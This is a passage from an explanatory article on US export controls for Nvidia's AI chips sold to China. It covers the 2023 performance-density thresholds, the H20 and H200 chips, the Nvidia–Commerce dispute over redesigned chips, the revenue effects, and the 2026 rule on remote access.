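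The A800 and H800 are the obvious candidates, but BIS did not name the chips in that passage or publish any measurements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, pointed out that BIS had removed the parameter Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around. CSET also wrote that Nvidia had developed those chips legally.

The finding is easy to accept for the A800, which probably lost only a few percent of the A100's speed on most training jobs. The H800 lost more of the H100's speed, but even if it took 30 percent longer to train a model, the top of the range that industry experts gave, it would still have been more than twice as fast as an A100.

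### From link speed to density

BIS first dropped interconnect bandwidth as a condition. In the preamble, though, it told a commenter who had asked how to calculate a chip's transfer rate that it was keeping the parameter. The new thresholds don't include it, and BIS said in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that it had removed it. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. Without the condition, exporters no longer had to judge whether a limit on a chip's links was permanent enough to count.

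With the condition on link speed gone, a processing score of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to require a licence for a data center chip. The A800 scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence, and slowing its links further would not have exempted it.

If BIS had stopped there, Nvidia could have slowed the A100's arithmetic by about 4 percent, left its links at full speed and sold it in China without a licence. Chinese companies could also have bought weaker chips in larger numbers. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 for this reason but found that this threshold alone would cover too many products, including discontinued data center chips and consumer gaming cards.

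BIS therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes all logic circuits made with three-dimensional transistors, but not separate memory stacks. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into the same area, so density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is.

The A100 and A800 use the same piece of silicon, which measures 826 square millimetres. Their density is:

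4,992 / 826 = 6.04

Suppose a manufacturer divided that design into three smaller chips. Each would score 1,664, below 4,800, and a customer could buy three to match the processing performance of one A800. But each would have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.04. The new rule would cover all three chips because they score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92. BIS said it had added the density measure to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones.

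The protection would not work if the manufacturer divided the design into six, because each chip would score 832 and need no licence at any density. But the buyer would have to connect six chips to do the work of one, with more traffic between them, which makes them a less attractive substitute. CSET explains that BIS counts the chips on a board together, so putting the six on one circuit board wouldn't help the manufacturer.

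The full thresholds for data center chips are as follows.

| Entry | Score | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notification |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notification |

BIS still reviews licence applications for China under a presumption of denial. It did not explain how it arrived at the density figure of 5.92, but a chip with that density and a score of 4,800 would measure about 811 square millimetres, close to the size of the A100 and H100.

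The V100, the 2017 processor that officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on in 2022, shows why BIS needed the second measure. It scores 2,000 and has an area of 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.5. A threshold of 1,600 on the score alone would have covered it, but under the combined test exporting it requires neither a licence nor a notification.

### Notification for chips below the limit

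For the chips in 3A090.b, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets companies export them without a licence under certain conditions. The exporter must have a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment to China. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notification. If they don't object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. If they object, it must apply for an ordinary licence. The exception doesn't cover sales to military users.

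The procedure let the agency learn of a chip just under the main limit before it reached China, and officials could stop the chip without writing a new rule. The government had no such procedure in 2022, when Nvidia could release the A800 without asking anyone.

BIS used the same procedure for powerful gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for home computers, scores about 5,300. The 2022 rule didn't cover it because its links are slow, but a threshold based on arithmetic alone would have put it in the same class as the A800. BIS exempted chips not "designed or marketed" for data centers if they score below 4,800, and required only a notification for those above. This new criterion depends partly on how a company advertises its product.

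The rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. BIS had seen reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

### The H20

Nvidia responded with another China-specific chip, the H20, which it began selling in 2024. Like the H800, it is a version of the H100. Its specifications list 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, so its score is the same either way:

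148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the threshold at which a chip of its density would need a notification. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, giving it a performance density of 2.9, which is below the other notification limit of 3.2. The H20 was therefore outside 3A090, and Nvidia didn't have to notify BIS before shipping it.

| Chip | Score | Performance density | NVLink (GB/s) | Requirement under the October 2023 test |
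|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | None |

Nvidia had reduced the A800's link speed but not its computing performance. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia kept the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 GB/s in the H20 and cut computing performance to 15 percent of the H100's.

This was a much more serious loss for training. It takes about two H20s to match the computing speed of one A800, and nearly seven to match one H800. By that measure, the new rule did what BIS wanted.

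The H20 is much better at running trained models. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, which the H20 reads in 3.5 milliseconds at 4,000 GB/s. The A800 needs 6.9 milliseconds and the H100 about 4.2. The arithmetic for each token is roughly two operations per parameter, or 14 billion operations, which takes the H20 less than 0.1 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 is therefore faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed.

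The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. H100s would still be better for a busy service, but the H20 was useful, and it became more so from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

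BIS had written the October 2023 thresholds with training in mind and had set none for memory bandwidth. This allowed a chip like the H20, just as the joint test had allowed the A800.

### The dispute over redesigned chips

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned at a defence forum in California on 2 December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" so that it could still do AI, she would control it the very next day. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's clear guidelines and working on products that complied with them. Huang had said much the same about the A800 a year earlier.

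Nvidia and Raimondo disagreed about what a numerical limit is for. Nvidia treated a published limit as defining what exporters may sell, so the government had chosen to allow any product below it. Designing a chip takes years and a great deal of money, so a company needs to rely on the limit. Raimondo treated the limit as a means of keeping certain capabilities out of China. On that view, if a chip just below the limit still provides those capabilities, the government has a reason to move the limit.

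BIS had already called such products workarounds, though less directly in the case of the A800 than some summaries suggest. In the preamble, it used the word for buying many small chips in place of a large one, and in the press release it said the density threshold would "preempt future workarounds". The law firm Baker McKenzie described the technical changes more broadly as a response to workarounds of the former control. Raimondo said in the BIS press release that the update would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions".

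Nvidia has the stronger legal argument. BIS chose the thresholds and restricted only chips that exceeded both, and government sources later admitted to CSIS that officials had foreseen a chip that exceeded only one. CSET likewise described the 2023 changes as addressing gaps in the original controls. On this account, the 2022 threshold was at fault. The remedy supports that view, since BIS could have lowered the bandwidth condition to 300 GB/s but dropped it instead.

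The A800 was legal, but that doesn't show that the government had meant to allow it. BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to train large models, and the A800's limits hardly reduced that ability. When Nvidia launched the chip, it also knew that BIS was still taking comments on the scope of the rule.

Raimondo soon softened the warning. Later that December she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, because most were for commercial use, but that it could not sell its most powerful ones. She said Huang had told her that Nvidia did not want to break the rules and had asked what they were. Her department did not place export controls on the H20 before she left office in January 2025.

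### Nvidia's sales in China after the rule

In her November 2023 CFO commentary, Kress wrote that China and the other affected destinations had consistently provided about 20 to 25 percent of data center revenue, and that she expected this contribution to fall significantly. In the next quarter, which ended in January 2024, China's share was a mid-single-digit percentage.

Data center revenue was $14.5 billion in the first of those quarters, so the earlier share was worth between $2.9 billion and $3.6 billion. Sales to China would have been about $0.9 billion at 5 percent of the next quarter's $18.4 billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure includes other countries, but the loss was probably at least $2 billion in one quarter, several times the $400 million that Nvidia had warned about in August 2022. Total data center revenue rose 27 percent because demand elsewhere more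 than made up for the loss.

Unlike in 2022, Nvidia had no substitute ready and had only begun to ship small quantities of chips that needed no licence. H20 sales reached $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about 12 percent of data center revenue, even though the government restricted the chip before the quarter ended.

### The H20 licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. As in August 2022, it acted through a notice to the company and cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

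The 2025 notice made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again. Unlike the 2022 test, it set no minimum processing score, so a chip with modest processing power could need a licence because of its fast links alone. The notice bound only Nvidia and did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use, more than six times the November 2022 charge. This time it attributed the charge directly to the licence requirement.

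The government reversed course within months. It began granting H20 licences in August 2025, and President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Nvidia assumed no H20 sales in its forecast for the next quarter, and by late October it had earned only about $50 million under the licences, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025), a summary of the company's quarterly filing. The government's share of that would be about $7.5 million. Chinese authorities had meanwhile questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

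### H200 sales in 2026

Late in 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications individually, subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a 25 percent tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China.

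The H200 has the H100's arithmetic speed and its full link speed. Its score is more than three times that of the A800, which BIS restricted in 2023 for being too capable. The government had not raised the threshold since then. It still required a licence but was now willing to grant one to vetted buyers. In 2022, anyone in China who was not subject to another restriction could have bought an A800 without a licence.

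China then became the main obstacle. In July 2026 more buyers were getting US licences, but deliveries were negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips arrived in August under import permits that Beijing issued case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 H200s, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

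Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the H200. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits are the most likely cause, since AsiaOne cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. At the end of 2026, Nvidia could therefore get American licences to sell China far better chips than the A800, but it was not shipping any of them.

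### Remote access

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. A commenter raised this with BIS after the 2022 rule, and the agency replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. It acted in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is a combined score of 12,000,000, which the firm says can apply across several data centers if they work as one.

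BIS kept the measure it had made decisive in 2023 and applied it to whole groups of chips. The limit equals about 2,400 A800s or 760 H200s. The 1,024 A800s that Baichuan used to train its models would total 5.1 million on this measure, well below the limit. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would total about 32 million, nearly three times the limit.
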